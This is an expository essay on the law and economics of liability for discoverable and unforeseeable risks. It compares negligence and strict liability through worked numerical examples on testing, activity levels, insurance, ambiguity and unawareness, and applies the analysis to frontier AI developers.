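# Discoverable and unforeseeable risks in liability law, and what the difference means for frontier AI

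## Liability rules and when they pay a firm to look for risks

Tort law is the part of private law that determines when someone who has suffered harm can recover the loss from whoever caused it, as when a pedestrian sues a driver, a neighbour sues a polluting factory, or a patient sues a drug maker. Such claims compensate people after the harm, but lawyers and economists also study how the prospect of a claim affects behaviour beforehand. A company that expects to pay for the harm its products cause has a reason to make them safer.

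The reason is weaker when the company does not know that the danger exists. A risk is *discoverable* if research available to the company before release would probably have revealed it, and *undiscoverable* if no such research would have. This distinction has mattered for asbestos, donated blood and vaccines, and it now matters for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Developers test these models before release but still learn about some of their behaviour afterwards.

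Liability can give a firm a financial incentive to look for discoverable risks, though some liability rules reward the firm for not looking. It cannot lead a firm to discover risks that no research would have revealed. If liability helps with those risks, it must do so in another way, such as by changing how much of the risky activity firms do.

### Care and activity level

Most accident claims fall under one of two rules. Under *negligence*, an injurer pays only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, an injurer pays for the harm he causes, however careful he was. Negligence is the dominant rule (Shavell 2005, *Liability for Accidents*), and courts apply strict liability mainly to certain especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed much of the theory that follows.

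The theory begins with how much *care* is worth taking, where care means the precautions an injurer takes while carrying on an activity. Losses are weighted by their probability, so a 10 percent chance of losing $100,000 counts as a loss of $10,000. In an example from *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002), an accident would do harm of 100 and has a 15 percent chance of happening if the injurer takes no care. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10 percent, while high care costs 6 and lowers it to 8 percent. The cost of care plus the expected harm is therefore 15 with no care, 13 with moderate care and 14 with high care. Moderate care is best, even though high care would prevent more accidents, because moving from moderate to high care costs another 3 and reduces expected harm by only 2.

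Both rules lead a rational injurer to take moderate care. Under strict liability, he bears the total cost, so he picks the option that makes it smallest. Under negligence, if courts set the required standard at moderate care, an injurer who meets it spends 3 and owes nothing when an accident happens anyway, whereas one who takes no care can expect to pay 15. Strict liability requires a court to establish only the harm and who caused it, while negligence also requires it to determine how careful the injurer was and how careful he ought to have been. To decide how careful he ought to have been, the court needs some idea of what each precaution costs and how well it works.

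Strict liability and negligence differ more seriously in their effect on *activity level*, which is how much of an activity someone carries on, if any. This is the main result of Shavell (1980), *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Careful drivers still sometimes hit pedestrians, and every extra mile adds to the expected number of accidents. Under negligence, a careful driver does not pay for those accidents, so he has no reason to consider them when he decides whether to make a trip. Strict liability makes him pay, so he drives only when the trip is worth more to him than the harm he can expect to do.

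In the care example, each outing by a careful injurer costs 13 in all, 3 for care and 10 in expected harm, but under negligence he pays only the 3. If the outing is worth 8 to him, he will go, and society is 5 worse off. In general, let *b*(*z*) be the benefit from engaging in the activity *z* times, *x*\* the cost of the best level of care, and *p*(*x*\*)*h* the expected harm that remains despite that care. The activity level is best when the benefit of one more outing, *b*′(*z*), equals *x*\* + *p*(*x*\*)*h*, but a careful injurer under negligence continues until *b*′(*z*) has fallen to *x*\*. The excess activity is therefore greatest when a lot of expected harm remains despite care, and a danger that nobody knows how to guard against is an extreme case.

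Liability rules affect how much a business sells by changing its prices. Under negligence, a taxi firm that takes due care is not liable for accidents, so its fares leave out their cost and it carries too many passengers. Strict liability raises the fare by the expected cost of harm to pedestrians, which reduces demand.

Courts don't treat excessive activity as negligent because they would have to decide how many miles a particular person ought to drive and find out how many he did drive. Shavell extends the point to any precaution that a court can't easily observe or judge. The negligence standard can include a driver's speed, but probably not how often he glances in his mirror. Negligence therefore gives him little reason to glance often enough, while strict liability does, because he pays for any harm that results from not looking. Research inside a company can raise the same difficulty.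 A court may be able to see which tests the company ran, but it will find it much harder to identify tests that nobody proposed.

When the victims are the firm's own customers, the market can partly substitute for liability. Shavell finds that diners who know the risk of food poisoning take it into account and so buy the right number of meals, even under a negligence rule. If they underestimate the risk, they buy too many. The market can't correct for a danger that neither buyers nor sellers know about.

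Victims can also affect the risk. Pedestrians, for example, can walk less or cross more carefully. In that case, no liability rule based on the two sides' care leads both to choose the right level of activity. Shavell recommends strict liability (with a defence against careless victims) where the injurer's activity matters more, and negligence where the victim's does.

### Four states of ignorance

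This all assumes that the injurer can estimate the probability of an accident. "The firm did not know" can describe at least four situations in which the firm can't estimate that probability at all, or can't estimate it correctly.

- The risk is known to science but not to the firm. Someone has published the finding and nobody at the firm has read it.
- The risk is discoverable at a cost. No one has found it yet, but a study that the firm could commission would probably do so.
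- The risk is learnable only from use. Laboratory work and trials of any feasible size would miss it, and it shows itself after many people have used the product, or used it for long enough.
- The risk is not yet conceived. Nobody has thought of the harm, or of the product as a possible cause of it, so nobody would know which test to run.

The *state of the art* is the scientific and technical knowledge available when a firm releases a product. In *Liability for Unknown Risks*, the law-and-economics scholars Faure, Visscher and Weber separate risks that could be known from the state of the art from risks that could not, because liability can induce firms to acquire existing knowledge in the first case and to advance the state of the art in the second. They add that keeping up with even published science may cost a small operator more than it could save by acting on what it learned, so its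 ignorance of a published risk can be reasonable.

Lee's *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* starts with products whose danger nobody can know until some consumers have been harmed. Their injuries provide the knowledge that protects later consumers, and lawyers disagree about whether the seller should be immune from the injured consumers' claims.

Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2024), in *Tort Liability and Unawareness*, use *unawareness* to mean not having conceived of a risk, and they distinguish several forms. A person may be unaware of a possible act (a technology that no one has invented), a possible consequence (a disease that no one has described), or a link between a familiar act and a familiar consequence. Unawareness differs from having only a vague idea of the odds. Someone who doesn't know whether a battery's chance of catching fire is one in a thousand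 or one in a million is still aware that it could catch fire.

When a person becomes aware of a new possibility, she has to lower the probabilities she gave the old ones. In the account that Chakravarty and colleagues take from the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, the old probabilities shrink in proportion. Suppose an engineer believes that a battery has a 90 percent chance of working and a 10 percent chance of leaking, and then learns that it might also burn. If she gives fire a probability of 10 percent, the other two fall to 81 and 9 percent, and working stays nine times as likely as leaking. The procedure does not supply the 10 percent for fire, so she has to get it from somewhere else. Before she thought of fire, she had no probability for it that she could revise.

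The boundaries between the four states are gradual. If a drug injures one patient in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 patients has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one case, and a trial with 30,000 has about a 95 percent chance. Even in the larger trial, doctors who saw a single case might well attribute it to something else. Whether such an injury is "discoverable at a cost" or "learnable only from use" depends on how large a trial is considered feasible. An unconceived risk can also turn up in a study designed for another purpose or in an open-ended search for problems, so broad research has some chance of finding risks that no targeted test would have looked for.

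Risks also move between the states over time. One injury report may be enough to make a hazard conceivable, and a hazard that only shows up in use becomes easy to study once the product is on the market. A claim that a risk was unknowable therefore needs to include a date. The economists Jörg Finsinger and Jürgen Simon, quoted by Faure and colleagues, observe that producers are the first to collect hints of a risk and then evidence of it.

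### What a test is worth

An example with invented numbers shows what research is worth when nobody is sure whether there is a danger to find. A firm plans an activity that has a 0.2 probability of being dangerous. The activity does no harm if it is safe, but if it is dangerous it does harm of 100, or 20 if the firm takes special care, which costs 30.

Without more information, a firm that takes no special care faces an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 = 20. Taking special care costs 30 for certain and leaves an expected harm of 0.2 × 20 = 4, for a total of 34. The firm's best choice is therefore to take no special care.

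Now suppose that a perfect test exists. Four times in five it shows that the activity is safe, and the firm spends nothing on care. One time in five it reveals the danger, and the firm spends 30 on care and leaves harm of 20. The expected cost falls to 0.2 × 50 = 10. The *value of information* is the expected saving from acting on what research reveals, and here it is 20 − 10 = 10. As Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) stress in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, the firm makes this saving only if it learns of the danger before an accident, because afterwards it can no longer do anything about it.

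Real tests miss things. Let *q* be the *detection probability*, the chance that the test reveals a danger that is really there, and suppose that it never raises a false alarm. With probability 0.2*q* the firm finds the danger and the cost is 50. With probability 0.2(1 − *q*) the danger is present, the test misses it, and the harm is 100. The expected cost is

0.2*q* × 50 + 0.2(1 − *q*) × 100 = 20 − 10*q*.

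The test is worth 10*q*. (After a clean result the firm still does best to take no special care, because a clean result makes danger less likely than it was before.)

This makes discoverability a matter of degree. For a risk that is known to science but not to the firm, *q* is close to 1 and the "test" may be a week of library research. For a risk that is discoverable at a cost, *q* is fairly high, but the test costs more. If only use would reveal the harm, *q* is close to 0 before release. An unconceived risk has no specific test, and so no *q*, but there is a modest chance that general probing will find something by accident.

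Suppose the test costs 4. It is then worth running if 10*q* exceeds 4, which means *q* must be above 0.4. So a test with *q* at 0.45 can still be worth running, even though it will more likely than not miss the danger. But a test that cost 12 would not be worth running even if it were perfect, and the firm would be right to stay ignorant of a perfectly discoverable risk.

The 10 in 10*q* is the initial probability of 0.2 multiplied by the 50 that the firm saves by knowing about a real danger. If the firm had good reason to put the initial probability at 0.05, even a perfect test would be worth only 2.5, and the firm should not pay 4 for it. Whether a firm ought to have tested therefore depends on how likely the danger looked beforehand, how much the firm could have done about it, how good the test was and what it cost.

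### Who runs the test

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, examined whether liability leads a firm to run such a test when it should. Faure and colleagues explain his reasoning in some detail, and it applies to the example. If the perfect test costs 4, running it lowers the total cost to everyone from 20 to 14, so the firm should run it.

Under strict liability, running the test pays. A firm that skips the test expects to pay 20 in damages. A firm that runs it expects to pay 14: 4 for the test, 6 for care (which costs 30 and is needed one time in five) and 4 in damages for the harm that remains. Because the firm bears every cost and receives every saving, its expected cost equals society's. It will therefore also skip tests that cost more than they save.

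Negligence comes in two versions, which have opposite effects on a firm's incentive to test. In one, the court judges the firm by what it actually knew. A firm that did not test knew only that there was a one-in-five chance of danger, which was too low to justify special care. It was not negligent in taking none, so it pays nothing, and the people it harms bear the whole expected loss of 20. If it had tested, it would have spent 4 on the test and, one time in five, another 30 on the care it was then obliged to take, for an expected cost of 10. Even if the test were free, testing would leave the firm 6 worse off.

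In the other version, the court judges the firm by what it *should* have known. It first asks whether the test was worth running. Here it was, so a firm that skipped the test and did harm is liable, and can expect to pay 20. Taking care without testing would also protect the firm from liability, but it would cost 30. If the firm runs the test and acts on the result, it pays 4 for the test and an expected 6 for care, and owes nothing for the harm that remains, so it chooses to test.

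With a perfect test at a price of 4, the expected costs are these:

| | No test | Test | Does the firm test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to everyone together | 20 | 14 | It should |
| Cost to the firm under strict liability | 20 | 14 | Yes |
| Cost to the firm under negligence, judged by what it knew | 0 | 10 | No |
| Cost to the firm under negligence, judged by what it should have known | 20 | 10 | Yes |

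The same pattern holds when the test is imperfect. Strict liability and "should have known" negligence both lead the firm to run the test when *q* is above 0.4 and to skip it when *q* is lower. "What it knew" negligence never leads the firm to run the test in this example.

That last result holds only if the danger initially looked unlikely. If the initial probability is 0.5 instead, the expected total is lower when an uninformed firm takes care (40) than when it doesn't (50), so a court would require care even under the lenient version. The firm then chooses to test, because the test may show that the activity is safe and spare it the 30 it would spend on care. It pays an expected 19 if it tests and 30 if it stays ignorant. Ignorance therefore benefits a firm only when the danger seemed too improbable for an ignorant firm to act on, but those are the dangers that research is most needed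 to reveal. A firm that tests and gets bad news also has a motive to hide the result, as the legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar has argued.

Faure and colleagues conclude that courts should look at what the injurer should have known. They therefore argue that a firm should not escape liability merely because the danger was beyond the state of the art, since the firm's own research might have found it and cost less than the discovery was worth. They would expect more knowledge from those who can get it more cheaply, and would expect some firms to know more than the published science contains.

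*Operational Agency (2026)*, a legal analysis of responsibility for harm by AI systems, applies much the same standard to AI developers. It relies on the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law, for the principle that people with superior skill must take care that matches their skill. It expects a prudent developer to understand how its models fail and to act on what its own systems reveal. It compares a developer that ignores warning signs it already has with a tugboat operator who never acquired the means of learning about a danger, and finds the developer's position arguably worse. This reasoning fits a developer that already has alarming test results, but one that never ran the test is in the same position as the tugboat operator. The case against that developer depends on showing what the test would have found.

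A court has to decide after the event whether the firm should have discovered the risk, and it can err in either direction. If it is too ready to accept that nobody could have known, the firm is back under the lenient version. If it asks only whether the firm's precautions suited the actual danger, and ignores what it would have cost to discover that danger, firms will do too much research. In the example, a firm facing such a court would pay up to 14 for a test that is worth 10, because meeting the standard of care also relieves it of liability for the expected 4 in remaining harm. Bajtelsmit and Thistle report an argument of this kind by Shavell and Louis Kaplow. *Hindsight liability*, which judges a product by what is known at trial, also tends to encourage too much research.

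The 1980 result holds even when negligence gives a firm the right incentive to do research. Under negligence, a firm that has tested and taken care pays 10 of the 14 its activity costs in all, leaving the same 4 unpaid. If the activity is worth 12 to the firm, it goes ahead under negligence but stays out under strict liability, where it would pay all 14.

### Limited funds, insurance and secrecy

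So far, strict liability looks like the better rule. It leads the firm to do the right amount of research and choose the right activity level, and courts do not have to guess the results of experiments that were never run. But this argument assumes that the firm can pay for the harm it causes, that it cares only about average outcomes, and that its test results affect only its own precautions.

*Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi and Strulovici, 2020) drops the assumption that a firm can be made to pay for all the damage it may cause, and finds that firms that can't be do less checking before launch than would be best for society. Suppose the firm in the example can pay at most 60. Under strict liability, it expects to lose 12 if it skips the test (60 one time in five) and 14 if it runs it, so it skips it. It would have to be able to pay at least 70 of the 100 for the test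 to be worthwhile. Negligence judged by what the firm should have known gives a somewhat stronger incentive to test. Running the test costs the firm 10 under that rule, so testing is worthwhile for any firm that can pay more than 50. Neither rule gives much incentive to test to a firm whose possible harms are many times larger than its assets.

Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can discourage a firm that dislikes risk from investigating how dangerous it is. An uninformed firm can buy cover at the average price and turn its uncertain liability into a fixed premium. A firm that investigates first may find that it is one of the dangerous ones and faces a large bill for care and cover. Research lowers the average cost but exposes the firm to that risk, which it can avoid by staying uninformed and buying insurance. The value of information to the firm can therefore be negative under strict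 liability as well as under negligence. Bajtelsmit and Thistle also note that ordinary practice offers a partial remedy, since insurers usually renew liability policies each year and can charge more to firms with a bad record.

One firm's research can also be useful to others. If ten firms like the one in the example face the same hazard, a perfect test that costs 40 would save them 100 in total, but no single firm will pay 40 to save 10. Faure and colleagues see an advantage in public regulators, who can do the research once and share the result through their rules. But they doubt that regulators will often discover new dangers themselves, because the people closest to the production process work for the firms.

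Lee studies harm that becomes knowable only after early consumers have suffered it, when the public is watching the seller and strict liability sets damages equal to the harm. The seller has a motive to test too much, in secret, so that it can withdraw or repair a harmful product and make the public less likely to notice what happened. It also has a motive to test too little, because a whistle-blower might leak a bad result. Lee finds that correcting these distortions under strict liability would require punitive damages tailored to the course of events, and that immunity for the unknowable harm could remove the inefficiency more simply. This qualifies Shavell's 1992 result, but only for harm that was unknowable at first, so it gives no reason to excuse a seller for harm that a test before release would have caught.

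Chakravarty and colleagues give another argument for negligence. Once a lawsuit reveals a harm that nobody had conceived of, every other firm with a similar product needs to know how likely it is and what to do about it. Under negligence the court has to say what reasonable care would have been, which gives those firms information about the probability of the harm. Under strict liability the court orders payment without settling that question, so each firm must work out the probability and the precautions for itself. A negligence ruling can therefore make a previously unconceived risk known to anyone who reads the law reports.

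It is hard to say how much weight this argument deserves. The information arrives only after someone has been hurt, its quality is limited by how well the court understands the technology, and a case that settles out of court sets no standard for anyone. The accident model behind the argument also holds activity levels fixed, so it leaves out the main flaw Shavell found in negligence.

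## What strict liability does when no test would find the risk

Suppose no test for the danger exists, so *q* is 0. The firm in the example still faces a 0.2 probability that its activity is dangerous, and a dangerous use still does harm of 100. Research was worth 10*q*, so it is now worth nothing, and the firm is right to spend nothing on it. Special care would still cost more than it saves. But under strict liability the firm must pay for any harm that follows, so each use of the technology costs it an expected 20 in damages.

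### Doing less, and general precautions

Having to pay expected damages of 20 per use affects how much the firm uses the technology. Suppose it has four possible uses, worth 5, 15, 25 and 35. Under negligence it goes ahead with all four, since it is not being careless and will owe nothing. The four uses bring in 80 and do expected harm of 80, so society gains nothing overall. Under strict liability the firm drops the uses worth 5 and 15, because each is worth less than the damages it can expect to pay. It then exposes people to the danger less often, even though it knows no more about it. The two dropped uses would have produced benefits of 20 and expected harm of 40, so dropping them saves society 20.

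Strict liability can also affect which version of an activity people choose. As *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* points out, a careful SUV driver imposes more risk on other people than a careful driver of a compact car, and negligence does little to discourage the choice of an SUV. A firm that could reach the same goal by a familiar method or a novel one faces a similar choice. If the firm expects the novel method to cause more unforeseen harm, strict liability makes it take that harm into account when choosing between them.

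A firm that can't guard against a particular danger can still take a *general precaution*, a measure that limits harm whatever its source. It can release a product in stages, monitor what happens to the first users, or make sure it can withdraw the product quickly. Suppose such a measure costs 3 per use and halves any harm. Expected harm per use falls from 20 to 10, so the total cost per use, including the precaution, falls from 20 to 13. The use worth 15 is now worthwhile, and the firm brings it back. Society's net gain from the technology rises from 20 to 36, because the precaution saves 7 on each of the two uses that were going ahead anyway and the restored use adds 2.

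Under negligence, the firm's choice depends on how courts treat harm that nobody could have predicted. Negligence law generally requires *foreseeability*, meaning that a reasonable person could have expected harm of the relevant kind. A court might still consider it careless to skip such a cheap precaution, in which case the firm takes it, carries on all four uses, and society gains 28. If the court treats the harm as unforeseeable, the firm owes nothing either way, so it skips the precaution to save the 3, and society's gain is 0. Under strict liability, the firm has a reason to take the precaution even if no court would have thought to require it, just as a driver has a reason to check his mirror.

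So far the firm has received the whole benefit of each use. Now suppose each use also gives other people a benefit of 10 that the firm can't charge for, called an *uncaptured benefit*. The use worth 5 to the firm is then worth 15 to society and costs 13, so society would gain 2. But the firm compares 5 with 13 and doesn't go ahead.

| | Uses that go ahead | Society's net gain | Net gain if each use also gives others 10 |
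|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, no general precaution | 4 | 0 | 40 |
| Strict liability, no general precaution available | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Negligence, courts require the precaution | 4 | 28 | 68 |
| Strict liability, firm takes the precaution | 3 | 36 | 66 |

If courts insist on the precaution, the two rules do equally well when the uncaptured benefit is 8 per use, and negligence does better when the benefit is higher. Faure and colleagues have this problem in mind when they discuss medicines, genetically modified crops and carbon capture, and it also comes up in the debate over frontier AI. They would use liability for unknown risks cautiously where an activity serves an important social goal. They also suggest that the state might bear the cost of some of these risks, as the US government did to get a swine flu vaccine onto the market.

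Relief that lowers damages can also lead the firm to drop the general precaution. To restore the use worth 5, a court would have to cut damages to a quarter of the harm, but the firm takes the precaution only if it pays at least 30 percent, because below that level the precaution saves it less than the 3 it costs. The firm would also drop the precaution if the state took over its liability entirely. Paying the firm 10 for each use and keeping full damages would avoid this problem, if someone could measure the uncaptured benefit.

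The calculation also assumes that the firm pays only for harm it caused, which is hard to ensure with a hazard that nobody yet understands. Under strict liability, a firm that also pays for harm that would have occurred anyway doesn't take too much care, because more care would not reduce those payments, but it may give up a worthwhile activity (Ben-Shahar 1997, *Causation and Forseeability*). In the example, if a quarter of the harm the firm pays for would have occurred anyway, its cost per use rises from 13 to about 16, and it drops the use worth 15.

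### Can a firm respond to a risk it cannot name?

The firm in the example knows that the probability of danger is 0.2. If the risk is undiscoverable, it is not obvious how a firm would get such a number, and some scholars deny that liability can do much good without one.

Faure and colleagues report the view of Hans-Bernd Schäfer and Claus Ott, who wrote a German textbook on the economics of private law. Schäfer and Ott argue that a firm can't base its decisions about care on a risk it doesn't know about. Taking more care would not make the harm less likely, because the risk would still be unknown. The firm also can't work out the right level of activity, because it doesn't know how much harm to expect. Fear of liability might drive it out of the activity altogether, which is a loss if the activity was worthwhile. Schäfer and Ott accept that liability can encourage research, but they oppose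 imposing it for risks beyond the state of the art.

Calabresi and Klevorick (1985), in *Four Tests for Liability in Torts*, took the contrary view that such liability can change how much care people take. They compared hindsight liability, under which an injurer can't tell in advance what standard he will have to meet, with negligence judged by what was known when he acted. Under hindsight liability, he may take too little care, or he may take too much because a little extra might free him from liability altogether, which is worth more to him than the reduction in harm is worth to society.

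These positions conflict less than they appear to. Calabresi and Klevorick describe people trying to guess a future negligence standard, and strict liability has no such standard to guess. Schäfer and Ott treat care as aimed at an identified harm, so their argument about care doesn't apply to general precautions. For example, a company that can withdraw its product within a day will limit the damage from a hazard it never identified. Schäfer and Ott's argument about activity level is stronger, but it assumes that the firm has no idea how likely harm is.

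Firms often suspect a risk even when no test would find it. *Learning by Negligence* (Goeschl and Pfrommer, 2015) cites a 1998 study reporting that more than half of the drugs approved in the United States later turned out to have serious adverse effects that pre-approval trials had missed. A company launching a new drug therefore has good reason to expect adverse effects it can't yet identify, and it can put a price on even that vague suspicion.

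An injurer can't account for liability for a harm that nobody has conceived, because it gives that harm a probability of zero, which makes the expected damages zero however large the award would be. Ben-Shahar credits the legal scholar Guido Calabresi with first stating this point explicitly, in 1975. Shavell extended it to very unlikely harms whose probability injurers badly underestimate, arguing that liability for them changes behaviour so little that it may not justify the cost of the lawsuits. But Ben-Shahar adds that someone may foresee none of the particular accidents and still recognise that an activity, such as handing a loaded gun to a child, tends to produce unforeseen ones. Liability for unforeseen harm can reduce such activities, while people who never see the danger at all may need another deterrent, such as criminal law.

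The firm doesn't need a very accurate estimate, either. Suppose the right probability is 0.2, the general precaution costs 3, and the firm has only a rough guess of the probability. With any guess between 0.06 and 0.24, the firm takes the precaution and carries on the three most valuable uses, as it should (leaving uncaptured benefits aside). With a guess of 0.3, it also gives up the use worth 15, which reduces society's gain by only 2. Large errors reduce the gain much more. If the firm's guess is below 0.05, it skips the precaution and carries on all four uses, and society's gain falls from 36 to 0. If its guess is above 0.64, it abandons the technology, and the gain is again 0.

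Faure and colleagues find no general answer to whether liability for unknown risks is desirable. They conclude that it is very difficult, perhaps impossible, for tort law to provide the best incentives where such risks are involved. That seems right about the best incentives, but strict liability could still improve on negligence wherever firms' suspicion of a risk is roughly in proportion to its actual size.

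The same article reports two opposing predictions about innovation. William Landes and Richard Posner argued that liability for unknown risks leads manufacturers to invest in safer technology instead of waiting for information. Peter Huber argued that such liability can keep a safer new product off the market, because the manufacturer prefers to keep paying for the known dangers of the old one. But a manufacturer that cared only about average costs would sell whichever product it expected to do less harm, other things being equal, because it pays for the harm from either. Huber's argument holds only if the manufacturer overestimates the new danger or dislikes unclear odds in themselves.

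### When the odds are unclear

Economists use the word *ambiguity* for situations in which people know what might happen but not how likely it is. The economist Luigi Franzoni studies who should bear losses of this kind. In Franzoni (2015), *Liability law and uncertainty spreading*, a firm can injure *n* people, each of whom would lose an amount *L*. Each party holds several beliefs about the probability of injury, perhaps because experts disagree, and the average of those beliefs, *p*, is correct. People dislike both risk and ambiguity, so an uncertain loss costs a victim more than its expected value *pL*. The additional cost, called the uncertainty premium, is approximately

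½*ρp*(1 − *p*)*L*² + ½*θVL*²

where *ρ* measures the victim's dislike of risk, *θ* measures the victim's dislike of ambiguity, and *V* is the variance of the beliefs. If two equally credible experts put the probability at 0 and 0.4, then *p* is 0.2 and *V* is 0.04. If both experts say 0.2, *V* is 0 and the second term disappears. Take a loss of 100 and set both *ρ* and *θ* at 0.005. When the experts disagree, the premium is 4 for risk and 1 for ambiguity, and the victim would pay 25 to avoid a loss whose expected value is 20.

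In this model both liability rules give the firm a reason to take care, so the choice between them depends on whether the firm or the victims would bear the smaller premium. Under negligence a careful firm pays no damages, and each victim bears the premium on his own loss. Under strict liability with full damages, the firm bears the premium on the combined loss. The premium grows with the square of the loss, so the firm's premium is larger when injuries tend to occur together. If the firm and the *n* victims dislike uncertainty equally and the correlation between injuries is *r*, the firm's premium is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times the victims' combined premium. With 1,000 victims, the two are equal if the injuries are independent. The firm's premium is about 100 times as large if *r* is 0.1, and 1,000 times as large if either everyone is injured or nobody is.

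Franzoni concludes that strict liability is better when injuries are uncorrelated and the victims are at least as averse to uncertainty as the firm, and that negligence is better when injuries are correlated and there are many victims. A badly assembled product usually hurts one buyer, but a bad design can hurt thousands. Franzoni observes that product liability law in the United States, Europe and Japan roughly fits this conclusion, with strict liability for faulty assembly and something close to negligence for faulty design. An undiscoverable hazard is more likely to lie in the design, so negligence appears to be the better rule for it under Franzoni's model.

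But a large company is probably less averse to a given loss than the person who suffers it, especially if its shareholders also own shares in many other companies. With 1,000 victims and a correlation of 0.1, strict liability is still better if the company's aversion to uncertainty is less than about a hundredth of each victim's. In a later draft, Franzoni says that the case for negligence needs stronger conditions than the case for strict liability. In the published version, *Liability Law under Scientific Uncertainty* (2017), strict liability is better when the injurer is less averse to uncertainty than the victim and can estimate the probability more precisely.

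Two other results in the 2015 paper bear on unknown dangers. The first is that damages under strict liability should be somewhat less than the full harm if the firm dislikes uncertainty at all. With full damages the firm bears all the uncertainty, so shifting a little of it to the victims helps the firm considerably and hardly burdens the victims. The second is that ambiguity justifies a higher standard of care only if the extra care narrows the range of beliefs about the danger. A smaller first release might do so, but an untried safety device might make the odds even less clear.

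The model would fail for a danger nobody has conceived, and Franzoni expressly excludes scientifically unknowable risks. It also requires beliefs that are correct on average, and its formula is an approximation for small losses, so it is of little use for catastrophes. The basic version holds the amount of activity fixed, so it leaves out the main advantage of strict liability in the four-use example.

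Teitelbaum (2007), in *A Unilateral Accident Model Under Ambiguity*, allows beliefs to be systematically wrong. When the odds are unclear, an optimistic injurer gives extra weight to the best outcome and a pessimistic one to the worst. More ambiguity therefore makes the optimist take less care and the pessimist take more. Neither strict liability nor negligence is generally efficient, but Teitelbaum's results suggest that negligence is more robust to ambiguity.

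This can happen in the example if an optimistic firm gives 80 percent of the weight to the outcome in which nothing goes wrong, and so treats the expected harm of 20 as if it were 4. Under strict liability, the general precaution costs 3 and appears to save the firm only 2 in damages, so the firm skips it. Under negligence, if the court requires the precaution, taking it frees the firm from the whole 4, so the firm pays the 3. Because meeting a negligence standard removes all liability, the firm has a reason to take care even when it badly underestimates the danger. The firm still carries on all four uses under both rules.

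A laboratory experiment by Pannequin and Ropaul (2015) supports the same conclusion. Participants acting as injurers decided how much to spend on reducing the size of a possible harm. When the probability of an accident was imprecise, participants under negligence chose the socially best amount whether they liked or disliked ambiguity, while strict liability did not give them efficient incentives. Such spending is close to a general precaution, so the result is evidence against relying on strict liability to produce general precautions. But the participants knew what kind of accident they faced, and a court might not know what standard to set for an undiscoverable hazard. *Ambiguity and Accident Law* (Chakravarty and Kelsey, 2016) also finds that negligence is likely to do better under ambiguity, and proposes combining it with punitive damages.

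### When nobody has conceived of the harm

People facing ambiguity know what could go wrong. In the model of Chakravarty and colleagues, people are unaware of some possible harms until a lawsuit reveals them. They show mathematically how other firms could infer the probability of a newly revealed harm from a negligence ruling.

In the simplest case, care is a number *x* between 0 and 1. It costs *x*² and removes a fraction *x* of the expected harm. Everyone believes an activity is safe, so the right level of care is 0. Then someone is hurt, and the lawsuit reveals that the activity causes harm *z* with probability *δ*. The total cost of the activity is now *x*² + *δz*(1 − *x*), which is lowest when *x* = *δz*/2. If the court makes this the standard of care, anyone who knows the size of the harm can calculate the probability, *δ* = 2*x*/*z*.

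For instance, if *z* is 2 and the court sets the standard at 0.3, the probability is 0.3. A firm whose care is twice as expensive should not copy that standard, but it can use the probability to calculate that its own best level of care is 0.15. A strict liability judgment only orders the first firm to pay 2 and does not include the probability.

The result depends on Chakravarty and colleagues' assumption that the court can learn *δ* from the case. They reason that both sides have an incentive to develop evidence about this probability because a negligence claim depends on it. But they acknowledge that the probability also matters in a strict liability case, where the parties may dispute foreseeability and causation. The parties could therefore produce some of the same evidence under either rule, and the advantage of negligence would be smaller than in the model.

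Their historical examples provide only limited support. Vietnam veterans sued the makers of the herbicide Agent Orange in 1979, and Dow Chemical announced in 1983 that it would permanently stop making the component that made the herbicide toxic. Retired American football players sued the National Football League over brain injuries in 2011, and the league announced a new concussion protocol in 2013. In both cases the change came about seven months before a settlement, so no court had set a standard of care when the defendant acted. The lawsuits may well have spread awareness of these harms, but lawsuits would do that under strict liability too.

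Neither rule affects behaviour in this model before the first injury is discovered, because people in it do not suspect that there are harms they have not thought of. Chakravarty and colleagues call this a shortcoming and point to later work by Karni and Vierø, in which people expect to make discoveries. A firm that expects discoveries could reserve some probability for harms not yet on its list, and strict liability would then affect it much as the 0.2 does in the example. The model, which also holds activity levels fixed, is therefore better suited to the period after a discovery, when firms need to know how to respond, than to the period before.

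### When only use can reveal the danger

Goeschl and Pfrommer study a technology that people can learn about only by using it. They assume that further laboratory tests would reveal nothing new (or would cost too much), and that everyone can observe the results of use. One of their examples is genetically modified crops, whose pollen may reach a neighbouring farm and prevent the neighbour from selling his harvest as unmodified. Controlled experiments can't settle how often this would happen in real fields.

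The model has two periods. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people could benefit from a new technology, and that its value to them ranges evenly from 10 down to 0. There is a 0.2 probability that it is dangerous to third parties. If it is, each use does harm of 70, or 30 if the user takes care. Taking care costs 6 per use and is worthwhile because it cuts the expected harm from 14 to 6. Each use therefore costs 12, made up of 6 in care and 6 in expected harm. If at least 4,000 people use the technology in the first period, everybody knows before the second whether it is dangerous.

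Under strict liability each user would have to bear the full cost of 12. Nobody values the technology at more than 10, so nobody uses it and nobody learns whether it is safe. That would be the right outcome if there were only one period. With two periods, society does better if the 4,000 people who value the technology most use it in the first. Their average benefit is 8 and their average cost is 12, so society loses 16,000 in that period. With a probability of 0.8, it then learns that the technology is safe, and all 10,000 people use it in the second period at an average benefit of 5, for a total of 50,000. If the technology proves dangerous, nobody uses it in the second period. The expected benefit in the second period is therefore 40,000, and the expected net gain over both periods is 24,000.

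A negligence rule makes this trial possible. A user who takes care pays only 6, so the 4,000 people who value the technology at more than 6 use it. Here the ordinary standard of care happens to produce the right number of users. If it took 6,000 users to reveal the danger, the court would have to relax the standard until due care cost 4. If 2,000 were enough, the court could tighten the standard until due care cost 8. Either change would control the number of users but make the level of care too low or too high. In the second period there is nothing left to learn for later, so strict liability is again the better rule.

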